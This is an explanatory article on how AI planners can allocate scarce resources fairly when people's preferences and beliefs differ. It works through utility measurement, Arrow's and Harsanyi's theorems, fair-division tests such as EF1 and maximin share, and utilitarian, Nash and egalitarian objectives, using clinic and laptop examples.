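# Fair resource allocation by AI when people's preferences and beliefs differ

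## What does an AI planner have to decide when people want and expect different things?

Resource allocation means dividing something scarce, such as money, staff time or housing, among people who could all use it. An allocation is one way of dividing it. The planner is the person or system that chooses the allocation on behalf of everyone else, and here it is usually an AI system. Most of the concepts come from welfare economics and from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision.

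Allocating a scarce resource is already hard, but it becomes harder when people value the resource differently, and harder still when they disagree about what a plan would lead to. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) lists what a planner has to settle before dividing anything: the resource being offered, the programme's goals, the information available about each person, and the number of people the programme can reach.

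### Where AI systems already allocate

In January 2026 the US government began using AI to evaluate requests for certain procedures under Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65 (Hongo, 2026, *Medicare's AI Experiment*). The pilot runs in six states and aims to cut "wasteful" treatment. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes an 83-year-old Seattle man with a painful back condition. Medicare refused his request for a steroid injection three times, and he didn't learn that AI had made the decision until the third refusal.

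State governments are bringing AI into food assistance, unemployment insurance and health cover for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). In Arkansas, an algorithm determined how much home care people could receive. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half no one on the state's staff could explain how it worked. European governments also use AI to decide who gets social support, according to *AI & Social Welfare Funders' Briefing* (2025), a critical briefing from the European AI & Society Fund, which funds advocacy groups. AI appeals to governments mainly because it speeds up decisions, but Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) note in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* that the speed has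 come with unfair denials and false accusations of fraud.

Simpler software can have the same power. Australia's aged-care assessors cannot change the results of the digital application they use, even when they judge a result clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

Many public agencies use algorithms to rank people for housing or school support. Moon and Guha (2026) describe two basic designs in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Under a hierarchical rule, the agency serves the highest-ranked group in full, then the next group, until the budget runs out. Under a weighted rule, each group receives a fixed share of the budget. Suppose 40 people at high risk and 60 at lower risk compete for 40 places. The hierarchical rule gives all 40 places to the high-risk group. A weighted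 rule that splits the places equally between the groups gives each high-risk person a 50% chance of a place and each lower-risk person a 33% chance. Somebody has to choose between these designs, even if predictions of risk improve.

General-purpose language models raise the same issue. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 of them handed out work in a simulated community, and most favoured total output over equality. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model on human feedback is also a kind of collective decision, since it merges many people's conflicting judgements into one score.

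### A clinic with two groups of patients

In an invented example, an AI planner sets the opening hours of a clinic that serves 90 day workers and 10 night workers. The clinic can staff a limited number of hours, and the planner has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Hours | Utility of each day worker (90 people) | Utility of each night worker (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day hours only | 10 | 0 |
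| B | Some night hours | 9 | 5 |
| C | An even split | 6 | 6 |

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person, judged by that person's own goals. For simplicity, everyone within a group is assumed to have the same utilities.

A planner might know only how each person ranks the plans. Day workers put A first, then B, then C, and night workers put them in the opposite order. Economists call this ordinal information, and any numbers in the right order express it. For the night workers, scores of 0, 1 and 6 for A, B and C express the same ranking as 0, 5 and 6. But the planner would surely want to know which scores are right, because plan B gives night workers most of what they could get from plan C if it scores 5, and very little if it scores 1. Cardinal information includes these distances between options as well as their order.

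The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard method for measuring the distances between a person's utilities. Frank Ramsey suggested it in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed it. The method finds the odds at which a person is indifferent between her middle option and a lottery between her best and worst options. A night worker with the utilities in the table would be indifferent between plan B for certain and a lottery with a 5/6 chance of plan C and a 1/6 chance of plan A, because 5/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 0 = 5. For a day worker, plan B would match a 3/4 chance of plan A and a 1/4 chance of plan C, because 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 9.

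The method assumes that people judge a lottery by its average utility, but they often don't. In a type of choice that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Whatever utilities a person assigns to these amounts, the two choices can't both maximise average utility. The utilities that a planner infers from choices between lotteries are therefore approximations, even when a thoughtful person answers honestly.

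### Goals and beliefs in a single preference

Opening hours have uncertain results, so people's preferences between plans also depend on what they expect. A person's beliefs, in decision theory, are the probabilities she assigns to the ways things might turn out. Expected utility is her average utility over those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility of a plan = Σ P(s) × u(outcome of the plan in s)

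Here s stands for a possible state of the world, P(s) for its probability, and u for the person's utility.

Suppose the clinic polls two residents on moving some day hours to the night. Both say no, and both give the present hours a utility of 5. The first resident works days and doesn't need a night clinic. She would lose some convenient appointments, so she gives night opening a utility of 4 whether or not anybody comes. The second resident would like a night clinic and gives a well-attended one a utility of 8, but he gives an empty one that replaces day hours a utility of only 2. He thinks the chance of good attendance is 20%, so his expected utility from night opening is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, well below 5.

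The two residents gave the same answer in the poll for different reasons. The second will favour night opening once he thinks the chance of good attendance is above 50%, so a month's trial with a full waiting room could change his mind, but no attendance figures would change the first resident's. A planner that learns only from stated preferences between plans cannot tell these residents apart, and may treat a mistaken forecast as a fixed preference.

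Decision theory offers a way to separate people's desires from their beliefs. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, people have desires about outcomes and beliefs about states of the world. Savage proved that if a person's preferences over a very large set of options obey certain axioms, those preferences determine a unique set of probabilities, along with utilities on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, if the second resident can stake a prize on either a full clinic or an empty one, and he chooses the empty one, he presumably thinks that result more likely. This inference works only if he would value the prize equally in both cases, and Savage's full result requires preferences over many options that nobody could actually choose. A planner that could separate desires from beliefs would still have to decide whose probabilities to use when residents disagree.

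### Can a planner compare one person's utility with another's?

Questions about lotteries measure each person's utility separately. A night worker's utilities would describe the same preferences if we doubled them all or added 100 to each. This is a serious problem for the planner. In the table, moving from plan A to plan B lowers each day worker's utility by 1 and raises each night worker's by 5, so the day workers lose 90 in total and the night workers gain 50. If we double the night workers' figures, their gain becomes 100 and exceeds the loss, although nobody's preferences have changed.

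In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, two people rank three holidays identically and accept the same lotteries between them. We could not learn from their choices whether the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and only from bad to quite bad for the other.

Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, regarded comparisons of utility between people as meaningless. A planner who agrees with him might use a rule that combines people's rankings of three or more options into a social ranking. Arrow's impossibility theorem applies if the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, puts one option above another whenever everyone does, and ranks any two options solely by how people rank those two. Any such rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's strict preferences always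 prevail. Amartya Sen later showed that using cardinal utilities does not remove the problem if they still can't be compared between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains.

Comparing people's welfare avoids Arrow's impossibility result, and fairly modest comparisons are enough. A planner might compare levels of welfare, for instance by judging that a night worker under plan A is worse off than a day worker under plan C. Or it might compare gains and losses, for instance by judging that a night worker gains five times as much from the move to plan B as a day worker loses. Either kind of comparison, applied throughout, allows rules that meet Arrow's conditions without a dictator.

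Whether the planner is entitled to such judgements depends partly on what welfare means. If it means pleasure, comparisons are hard to defend because people experience pleasure only from the inside. Comparisons are easier to defend if welfare means resources or the ability to do certain things. If it means getting what one wants, the planner could give everyone's favourite option a 1 and everyone's least favourite a 0, but it is doubtful that these scores are fair. In the clinic, a day worker's fall from 10 to 6 would count the same as a night worker's rise from 0 to 6. The encyclopedia's entry mentions a similar worry about people with expensive tastes. Someone content with cheap food would count as no better off on that diet than someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

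Rescaling also has a technical flaw, because it can make the ranking of two options depend on the costs of a third. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who build automated allocation systems, gives an example that divides each person's costs by the range of costs that person could face. Two options tie at first, but changing only the third option's costs alters those ranges and breaks the tie.

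The tutorial recommends deciding which comparisons the application can support and publishing that decision as part of the design. One of its cases is an electricity grid that cannot take all the power from its customers' solar panels. The operator can reasonably compare households' losses from a cut if they have identical panels and pay the same tariff, but not if the losses vary and only the households know them. Publishing such decisions seems sensible for AI planners in general, though disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true. The clinic example assumes that all the figures in the table share one scale, so both levels and differences are comparable.

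### What Pareto-optimality leaves open

One standard avoids comparisons between people. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. For example, a plan D with badly scheduled shifts might give day workers 8 and night workers 4. Plan B is better for everyone, so plan D is not Pareto-optimal and the planner can discard it.

Plans A, B and C are all Pareto-efficient. Any move away from plan A hurts the day workers, and any move away from plan C hurts the night workers, who have 6 there and at most 5 elsewhere. Moving from plan B to plan A hurts the night workers, and moving from plan B to plan C hurts the day workers. Doubling the night workers' figures would change none of this, because the standard compares each person's outcome only with her own outcome under other plans. For the same reason, it cannot rank a plan that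 leaves ten people with nothing against one that treats everyone alike, if both are efficient. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that in models without any comparison between people, all Pareto-efficient outcomes are equally desirable.

A planner that only minimised inequality could make everyone worse off. Hall and colleagues compare an outcome in which two people lose 1 and 2 with one in which they lose 3 each. Both people do better under the first outcome, but the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is lower for the second because the losses are equal.

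The planner therefore needs a further standard, which can be a test or an objective. A test is a condition that an allocation either passes or fails, such as Pareto-optimality or the requirement that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Several plans may pass a test, or none may. If the clinic requires a utility of at least 5 for everyone, plans B and C pass. If it requires 7, all three plans fail, and the planner can't tell from the test which is least bad.

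A welfare objective combines everyone's utilities into one score, such as their sum, minimum or product, and the planner picks the plan with the highest score. It can rank every plan, but a high score does not guarantee any particular person a decent result. Planners can combine an objective with a test by maximising the objective among the plans that pass. In the clinic, a floor of 5 rules out plan A, and the planner then uses the objective to choose between B and C.

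## What makes a division of goods fair when people value them differently?

Fair division is the mathematical study of how to share things among people who value them differently. Hugo Steinhaus published the first formal model in 1948 (Hsu, 2025, *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*). In that model, people divide a cake, which they can cut anywhere. But planners often have to allocate things that can't be divided, such as flats, hospital beds or places on a course.

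Suppose a planner has a laptop, a bicycle and a phone to divide between Ana and Ben. Ana values them at 6, 3 and 1, and Ben values them at 5, 1 and 4. Assume for now that their valuations are additive, meaning that each person values a set of goods at the sum of their values for the individual goods. Ana and Ben then both value the whole set at 10.

### Three basic tests

A division is proportional if each of n people gets at least one nth of the total value, by their own valuation. If M stands for all the goods, Aᵢ for the goods that person i receives and vᵢ for that person's valuation, the test is:

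vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M) / n for every person i

Ana and Ben each need at least 5. If Ana gets the laptop and Ben gets the other two goods, she has 6 and he has 1 + 4 = 5, so the division is proportional.

A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of people i and j

The same division also passes this test. Ana values Ben's goods at 3 + 1 = 4, less than her own goods, which she values at 6. Ben values Ana's laptop at 5, the same as his own goods.

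The two utilities add up to 11. The planner could raise the sum to 13 by moving the bicycle to Ana, who values it more than Ben does. Her utility would then be 9 and his would be 4. But Ben would value her two goods at 6, so he would envy her, and he would have less than half of what he thinks all the goods are worth.

A division is equitable if everyone gets equal utility by their own measure, so that vᵢ(Aᵢ) = vⱼ(Aⱼ) for every pair of people. None of the eight ways to divide the three goods between Ana and Ben is equitable. An equitable division can also be very bad. If Ana wanted only the laptop and Ben wanted only the phone, giving each the other's favourite would still be equitable, because both would have a utility of 0.

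With additive valuations, every envy-free division is proportional. Someone who envies nobody values her own share at least as much as each of the n shares. Adding up these n comparisons gives n × vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M), so she values her share at 1/n of the total or more. For two people, every proportional division is also envy-free, because someone who values her own share at half the total or more can't value the other share at more than half.

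With three people, everyone can get a third of the total value by their own valuation and still envy someone else. In an example from Hsu, the first person values three goods at 1, 2 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 2, and the third at 2, 0 and 1. If the first person gets the first good, the second person the second and the third person the third, each gets exactly a third of the total. But each would prefer a good that someone else holds, and a three-way swap would double everyone's utility.

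### Why envy-freeness suits people with different goals

To check whether Ben envies Ana, the planner compares two values on Ben's own scale. If we multiplied all his values by ten, he would still be indifferent between the laptop and the other two goods. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this kind of comparison intrapersonal in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*. Equitability is interpersonal because it compares Ana's value with Ben's, and multiplying Ben's by ten would turn their 6 and 5 into 6 and 50.

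Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by assuming that everyone gives the whole set of goods the same total value, as Ana and Ben do. This assumption makes equitability usable, but it can be doubted for the same reason as scoring everyone's favourite option 1 and least favourite 0.

To tell whether a division is envy-free, a planner needs only ordinal information, meaning which of two shares each person prefers. Proportionality requires more information because the planner must know what fraction of the total value each person assigns to their share, but this can be measured on each person's own scale.

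This makes both tests attractive for a planner that serves people with different goals. If Ana wants the laptop for her studies and Ben wants the phone to call his family, the planner does not have to decide which goal matters more. Ben can also check the result himself by asking whether he would swap his share for Ana's.

### Tests for goods that nobody can split

If the planner has only one laptop to give and two people want it, one gets it and the other gets nothing. Neither outcome is proportional, envy-free or equitable, so researchers have proposed weaker tests.

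| Test | Condition for each person | Can a planner always meet it when goods are indivisible and values are additive? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Her share is worth at least 1/n of the total | No |
| Envy-free | She prefers nobody else's share | No |
| Equitable | Her utility equals everyone else's | No |
| EF1 (envy-free up to one good) | Any envy disappears once some single good is removed from the envied share | Yes |
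| EFX (envy-free up to any good) | Any envy disappears whichever single good is removed | Yes for up to three people, unknown for four or more |
| PROP1 (proportional up to one good) | She has 1/n of the total, or would have it with one more good from someone else's share | Yes |
| Maximin share | Her share is worth at least what she could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and taking the worst | Yes for two people, not always for three or more |

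EF1 allows Ben's envy in the second division, because removing the laptop from Ana's share leaves only the bicycle, which Ben values at 1, less than his phone. The division fails EFX because removing the bicycle instead leaves the laptop, which Ben values at 5, more than his phone.

The maximin share extends a familiar way for two people to share a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Formally:

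maximin share of person i = the maximum, over all ways to divide M into n bundles, of the value to i of the worst bundle

Ana's best cut puts the laptop in one bundle and the remaining two goods in the other. The worse bundle is worth 4 to her, so her maximin share is 4. With the same cut, each bundle is worth 5 to Ben, so his maximin share is 5.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Utilities of Ana and Ben | Envy-free and proportional | EF1 | Maximin share |
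|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Bicycle, phone | 6 and 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laptop, bicycle | Phone | 9 and 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Bicycle, phone | Laptop | 4 and 5 | No | Yes | Yes |

The third division passes both of the weaker tests in the table, but the first division is better for Ana and just as good for Ben. A planner therefore has to check for Pareto-optimality separately. Hsu gives the extreme case of a planner who throws everything away, which leaves nobody with anything to envy. With additive values, a planner can get both EF1 and Pareto-optimality by maximising Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities.

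### Which tests imply which

Garg and Sharma (2025) worked out the relations between 22 fairness tests in *Exploring Relations among Fairness Notions in Discrete Fair Division*. They left out equitability because it compares different people's utilities. For additive values, the tests above form two chains:

- envy-free → proportional → maximin share → PROP1
- envy-free → EFX → EF1 → PROP1

A proportional division always gives each person at least their maximin share, because the worst of n bundles can't be worth more than the average, which is 1/n of the total.

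EF1 implies PROP1. Suppose a division is EF1. Then for each other person, removing one good from that person's share would end any envy Ana has of them. Let g be the good she values most among these. Each other share is worth at most vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g) to her. Adding up the n shares gives vᵢ(M) ≤ n × (vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)), so her own share together with g is worth at least 1/n of the total.

Neither EF1 nor the maximin share test guarantees the other. Ben's phone shows that a division can pass EF1 without giving everyone a maximin share. To see that the maximin share test doesn't guarantee EF1, suppose three people divide five identical goods, and two of them get one good each while the third gets three. Everyone has a maximin share, because the worst of three bundles can contain only one good. But a person with one good still envies the person with three after we remove one of those three goods.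 Even a proportional division can fail EF1, since one person can value their own share at a third of the total and another person's many goods at almost all the rest.

Sometimes no division gives everyone their maximin share, but a planner can always give everyone at least 7/9 of it (about 78%). *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) gives a case with four people and eleven goods in which every division leaves somebody with at most 20/21 of their share (about 95%). Such cases seem to be rare. Hsu reports that Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître generated 48,000 random problems with three to five people and up to eleven goods, and every one had a division that gave everyone their maximin share.

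Combining envy tests with equality of utility is harder. A division is equitable up to one good (EQ1) if nobody has less utility than another person would have after losing some single good. With additive values, a planner can always meet either envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) or EQ1, but Hosseini and colleagues prove that it can't always meet both. In their example, two people value the first of six goods at 55 and the other five at 1 each, while a third person values every good at 10, so everyone's total is 60. At least one of the first two people doesn't get the first good and so has at most 5. Under EQ1 the third person can then hold only one good, since with two she would still have 10 after losing one. The other five goods go to the first two people, so one of them holds at least three. The third person values those at 20 or more even after one is removed, but has only 10 herself,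 so the division fails EF1.

When two people's totals are equal, there is always a division that passes both tests. With larger groups, however, a planner may be unable to guarantee both little envy and nearly equal utility.

### The round-robin algorithm

Round-robin is a simple way to find an EF1 division:

1. The planner puts the people in some order.
2. Each person in turn takes the remaining good that he or she values most.
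3. After the last person has picked, the order starts again, until no goods remain.

If Ana goes first, she takes the laptop. Ben prefers the phone to the bicycle, so he takes it and leaves Ana the bicycle. This gives Ana 9 and Ben 4. If Ben goes first, he takes the laptop, Ana takes the bicycle and Ben gets the phone, which gives Ana 3 and Ben 9.

The proof that the result is EF1 compares any two people, i and j, from i's point of view. Suppose first that i picks before j. In each round, j's pick was still available when i chose, so i values her own pick at least as much. Adding up these values over all rounds shows that i does not envy j. If the goods run out partway through a round, i may have one good more than j, which only helps her.

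Now suppose that j picks before i, and set aside j's first pick, g. When i made her first pick, j's second pick was still available. When i made her second pick, j's third was still available, and so on. So i values each of her picks at least as much as j's next one, and adding them up gives:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g)

Removing g therefore ends any envy, as EF1 requires. For example, when Ben picks second, he compares his phone, worth 4, with Ana's second pick, the bicycle, worth 1.

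Round-robin did not produce the envy-free division in either order, and whoever went first got 9. If the planner tossed a coin for the first pick, Ana's expected utility would be (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 and Ben's would be (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5, which is at least as good for both as the envy-free division. Hosseini and colleagues cite a general result that, with additive values, a planner can always find a lottery that is envy-free in expectation and gives an EF1 division in every outcome. The person who loses the toss might still object that an average doesn't help them.

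### When values do not add up

A second laptop is usually worth less than the first, and a printer is worth little without ink. Additive valuations rule out both effects, and some of the results above fail when valuations aren't additive.

Hsu describes six goods and two people. The first person values any set at the number of goods in it. The second person does too, except that he values any set with at least two of the first, third and fifth goods at 10. Both people value each single good at 1, so round-robin can easily give those three goods to the first person. The second person then values his own share at 3 and the other share at 10. He would still value the other share at 10 if any one good were removed from it, so the division isn't EF1.

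Another method, envy-cycle elimination, gives an EF1 division whenever extra goods never make a share worse. The planner hands out one good at a time, always to someone whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied, some people must form a circle in which each envies the next, and the planner gives each of them the share they envy. This repeats until there is someone whom nobody envies. The next good may make others envy that person, but removing that good would end the envy.

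PROP1 is less robust, because sometimes no division satisfies it. Suppose two people divide the three parts of a machine, which is worth 2 to each of them when complete and nothing otherwise. One of them gets at most one part, and even with one more would have nothing of value, which is short of 1, half the machine's value. *Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Andersen, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2025) uses this example. It also proves that every EF1 division is PROP1 when valuations are submodular, meaning that a good never adds more value when a person already has more goods. Round-robin can fail EF1 for submodular valuations, but the paper shows that it still gives a PROP1 division as long as extra goods never make anyone worse off.

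In April 2026, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues settled the long-standing question of whether an EFX division always exists. *EFX Need Not Exist* gives a case with three people and eight goods in which no division is EFX. Each good has certain features, and a person gains nothing from having the same feature twice, so the valuations are submodular. The researchers first found a counterexample with the help of an automated logic solver, then worked out a version that people can check by hand. Three people can always reach an EFX division if there are seven goods or fewer, or if one good is left out.

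Guarantees for the maximin share also weaken when values aren't additive. *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (2026) covers people who could use their goods for any one of several projects and value a set by its best use. A planner can guarantee each of them 5/16 of their maximin share, compared with 7/9 for additive values. If we assume only that two sets are never worth more together than separately, the paper's guarantee shrinks as the number of people grows, though extremely slowly.

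The problem remains even when goods can be split. Giving everyone an equal part of each good always avoids envy, but if three community groups each need at least half of a hall, equal thirds are useless to all of them. *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* (Aziz, He and colleagues, 2026) studies such thresholds. It shows that a planner sometimes can't guarantee each of n people more than 1/n of their maximin share, which is the most a person could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one. With three goods and three people, for example, two people might each get a utility of 1 from any whole good and nothing from a part, while the third gets 1/3 from each good of which she has at least a third. Each person's maximin share is 1, because the first two could keep the goods whole and the third could cut every good into thirds. But if the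 first two each receive a whole good, the third can get only 1/3.

### Allocating from incomplete preferences

So far the planner has known everyone's values exactly. The envy-free division between Ana and Ben depends on that, because Ben values the two shares equally. If he really values the laptop at 5.1, he envies Ana.

EF1 is easier to achieve with limited information. Round-robin uses only each person's ranking of the individual goods, so when values are additive, a planner can guarantee EF1 without numerical valuations. But real rankings may contain errors. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) uses ordinal information to estimate people's values, then runs round-robin on the estimates, which keeps the largest envy within a known bound.

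People may also be unwilling to rank everything. Maruo, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Mechanism-Informed Learning for Fair Division*. They asked 2,000 people in Japan to rate 33 household chores by how much they disliked them and how long they took, and multiplied the two ratings to get each chore's burden. They hid 70% or 90% of each person's answers and trained a neural network to fill the gaps. The training penalised both wrong guesses and any envy in the resulting division, measured with people's true answers.

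The simplest competing method filled each gap with the average of that person's remaining answers. When two people shared the chores and 70% of the answers were missing, the best version of the new method left about a third as much envy as the best simple method. With 90% missing, it left about two-thirds as much. These figures come from training on 1,000 simulated groups. Most of the improvement at 70% came from predicting the missing answers well, and the penalty for envy added less.

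This is encouraging for AI planners, which will rarely get complete answers from anyone. But the network learns from other people's answers, so it could be least accurate for a person with unusual preferences. Maruo and colleagues also drew their test and training groups from the same survey, so a planner might do worse with a different population.

### Need and what people already have

Suppose Ana already owns a good computer and Ben has just lost everything in a fire. Their values for the three goods might partly reflect these circumstances, but the tests don't otherwise account for them, because the tests cover only the goods that the planner is handing out.

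One remedy is to give people unequal entitlements, though someone still has to decide what those are. Garg and Sharma define versions of the tests that weight each person by entitlement, so a person with twice Ana's entitlement should get twice her share.

In *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) distinguish equal treatment, which most fair-division research assumes, from equal outcomes. One of their examples is ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of calls each week. The charity prioritises mothers who engage less, often from marginalised communities, because it wants engagement to be equal across groups.

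Boehmer and Kreisel give each person an initial utility, b, and apply EF1 to the total:

bᵢ + vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ bⱼ + vᵢ(Aⱼ without some good g)

Under this test, nobody counts as envying a person who receives nothing. Even with four identical items, the test can be impossible to pass. Suppose Dina starts at 1 and values each item at 3, while Emil starts at 10 and values each item at 10. If Emil gets any item, Dina needs three, which bring her to 1 + 9 = 10, equal to Emil's starting value. Emil gets the remaining item and has 10 + 10 = 20. By his values, Dina has 1 + 20 = 21 even after losing one of her items, so he envies her. He envies her even more if she gets all four.

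Boehmer and Kreisel trace the failure to a disagreement about compensation. By Dina's values, she needs three items to make up the gap of 9 between them, but by Emil's values, one item more than covers it. They therefore propose a weaker test that sets aside some of the worse-off person's goods as compensation for the lower start, then applies EF1 to what remains. The goods set aside are counted at the values of people who started lower than Emil.

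An adapted round-robin always passes this test. Only the people with the lowest initial utility pick at first, and each other person joins once everyone already picking has reached that person's initial utility. Dina would take three items and reach a utility of 10, and Emil would then join and take the fourth.

The method requires putting initial utilities on a common scale, so it needs the comparisons between people that envy-freeness avoids. This seems manageable for ARMMAN, because the charity can measure engagement. Comparing one person's poverty with another's illness would be much harder.

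### Policies that everyone shares

Fair-division tests assume that each person receives a separate share. The clinic in the earlier example has one set of opening hours for all 100 patients, so no patient can prefer another's share. All three plans are therefore envy-free, including plan A, which gives the night workers nothing.

A planner could adapt proportionality by requiring that everyone get at least one hundredth of the utility of their favourite plan, which is 0.1 for a day worker and 0.06 for a night worker. Plan A fails this test, but a plan that gave night workers 0.1 would be hardly better and would still pass.

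Of the remaining plans, only plan C is equitable. But if the planner moves from B to C, each of the 90 day workers loses 3 and each of the 10 night workers gains only 1, and the test would still select C however large the day workers' loss was. The planner needs a welfare objective to account for the size of these gains and losses.

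## Should the planner maximise the sum, the minimum or the product of people's welfare?

Each of the three best-known welfare objectives is highest under a different plan for the clinic. The utilitarian objective is the sum of everyone's utilities, which is equivalent to the average when the population is fixed. The egalitarian objective, or max-min, is the utility of the worst-off person. Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, named after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in his theory of bargaining.

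| Objective | Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 900 | 860 | 600 | A |
| Nash | (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n) | 0 | 8.49 | 6 | B |
| Egalitarian | min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) | 0 | 5 | 6 | C |

The product of 100 utilities is awkward to read (it has 93 digits for plan B), so the table gives its hundredth root, the geometric mean, which ranks the plans in the same order.

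The sum stays the same when one person gains 1 and another loses 1, while the product stays the same when one person's utility doubles and another's halves. Moving from plan B to plan C cuts each day worker's utility by a third and raises each night worker's by only a fifth, so the product falls. Plan A's product is zero because the night workers get nothing, however much the day workers gain.

Sometimes every option leaves somebody with nothing, as when three people need two flats, so every product is zero. The usual remedy is to give as many people as possible a positive utility, then maximise the product of those people's utilities. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) includes this remedy in its definition.

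Max-min has a different problem with ties. A plan that gave day workers 8 and night workers 6 would score 6, the same as plan C, although it is better for 90 people and worse for nobody. The leximin rule breaks such ties by comparing the utility of the worst-off person under each plan, then the second worst-off, and so on until the two utilities differ. Here the ten lowest utilities are 6 under both plans, but the eleventh is 8 under the new plan and 6 under plan C, so the new plan wins. A plan chosen by leximin is always Pareto-optimal.

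### One family of objectives

All three objectives belong to the family of power means:

M_p = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Lower values of p therefore give more weight to people who are badly off. In the clinic, plan A scores highest when p is above about 0.68, plan C when p is below about −12.6, and plan B in between, so a planner could be quite unsure about the right p and still be confident in plan B.

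The same choice arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward fitted to people's comparisons of outputs. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) imagine two equally large groups, one with utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 for three outputs and the other with utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. The outputs tie on the sum, and they also tie if the developer pools everyone's comparisons, so training might settle on an output that half the people value at zero. If the developer learns each group's utilities separately, Nash welfare and max-min both select the middle output. Zhong and colleagues add that Bakker and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models towards consensus with isoelastic welfare functions, which rank outcomes in the same way as power means.

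### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Adding up utilities may look like an arbitrary way to combine them. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a planner has to do it, given these premises:

- Each person ranks uncertain plans by expected utility.
- The planner also ranks uncertain plans by the expected value of some score, W.
- Everyone, including the planner, uses the same probabilities.
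- The planner obeys the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the planner, and if one plan is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the planner prefers it.

The conclusion is that W must be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. In a shortened version, Ana and Ben might each get a laptop or nothing. Let getting nothing have a utility of 0 for each of them, and let W be 0 when neither gets anything. The planner compares two lotteries:

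- With the joint lottery, there is a 50% chance that both get a laptop and a 50% chance that neither does.
- With the split lottery, there is a 50% chance that only Ana gets one and a 50% chance that only Ben does.

Ana has a 50% chance of a laptop in both lotteries, and so does Ben. If each cares only about their own result, both are indifferent, and the Pareto principle makes the planner indifferent too. Since the planner ranks lotteries by their expected score:

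½ W(both) + ½ × 0 = ½ W(only Ana) + ½ W(only Ben)

Multiplying by 2 gives W(both) = W(only Ana) + W(only Ben), so the score for the two together is the sum of a part for Ana and a part for Ben.

When Ben gets nothing whatever happens, the planner must rank lotteries exactly as Ana does. Two expected-utility scales that rank all lotteries identically can differ only in their zero and their unit. The zeros match here, so Ana's part is her utility times some positive weight. The same reasoning applies to Ben's part. The argument works for any outcomes and any number of people, provided that each person's outcomes can be combined, at least hypothetically, with any outcomes for the others.

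The theorem assumes that people share the same probabilities, and it fails when their beliefs differ, as Pivato and Tchouante (2022) explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. If each day worker has a weight of 1 and each night worker a weight of w, plan A scores 900, plan B scores 810 + 50w and plan C scores 540 + 60w. Plan A is best if w is below 1.8, plan B if w is between 1.8 and 27, and plan C if w is above 27. All three plans are therefore compatible with the theorem.

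To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The planner can then measure everyone's utility on one scale and add the utilities without weights. But it can apply the principle only if it can tell when two people are equally well off, a comparison Arrow considered meaningless. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were unavoidable. An impartial planner that obeys his premises acts as if it had compared people's utilities, even if it has little evidence for the comparison.

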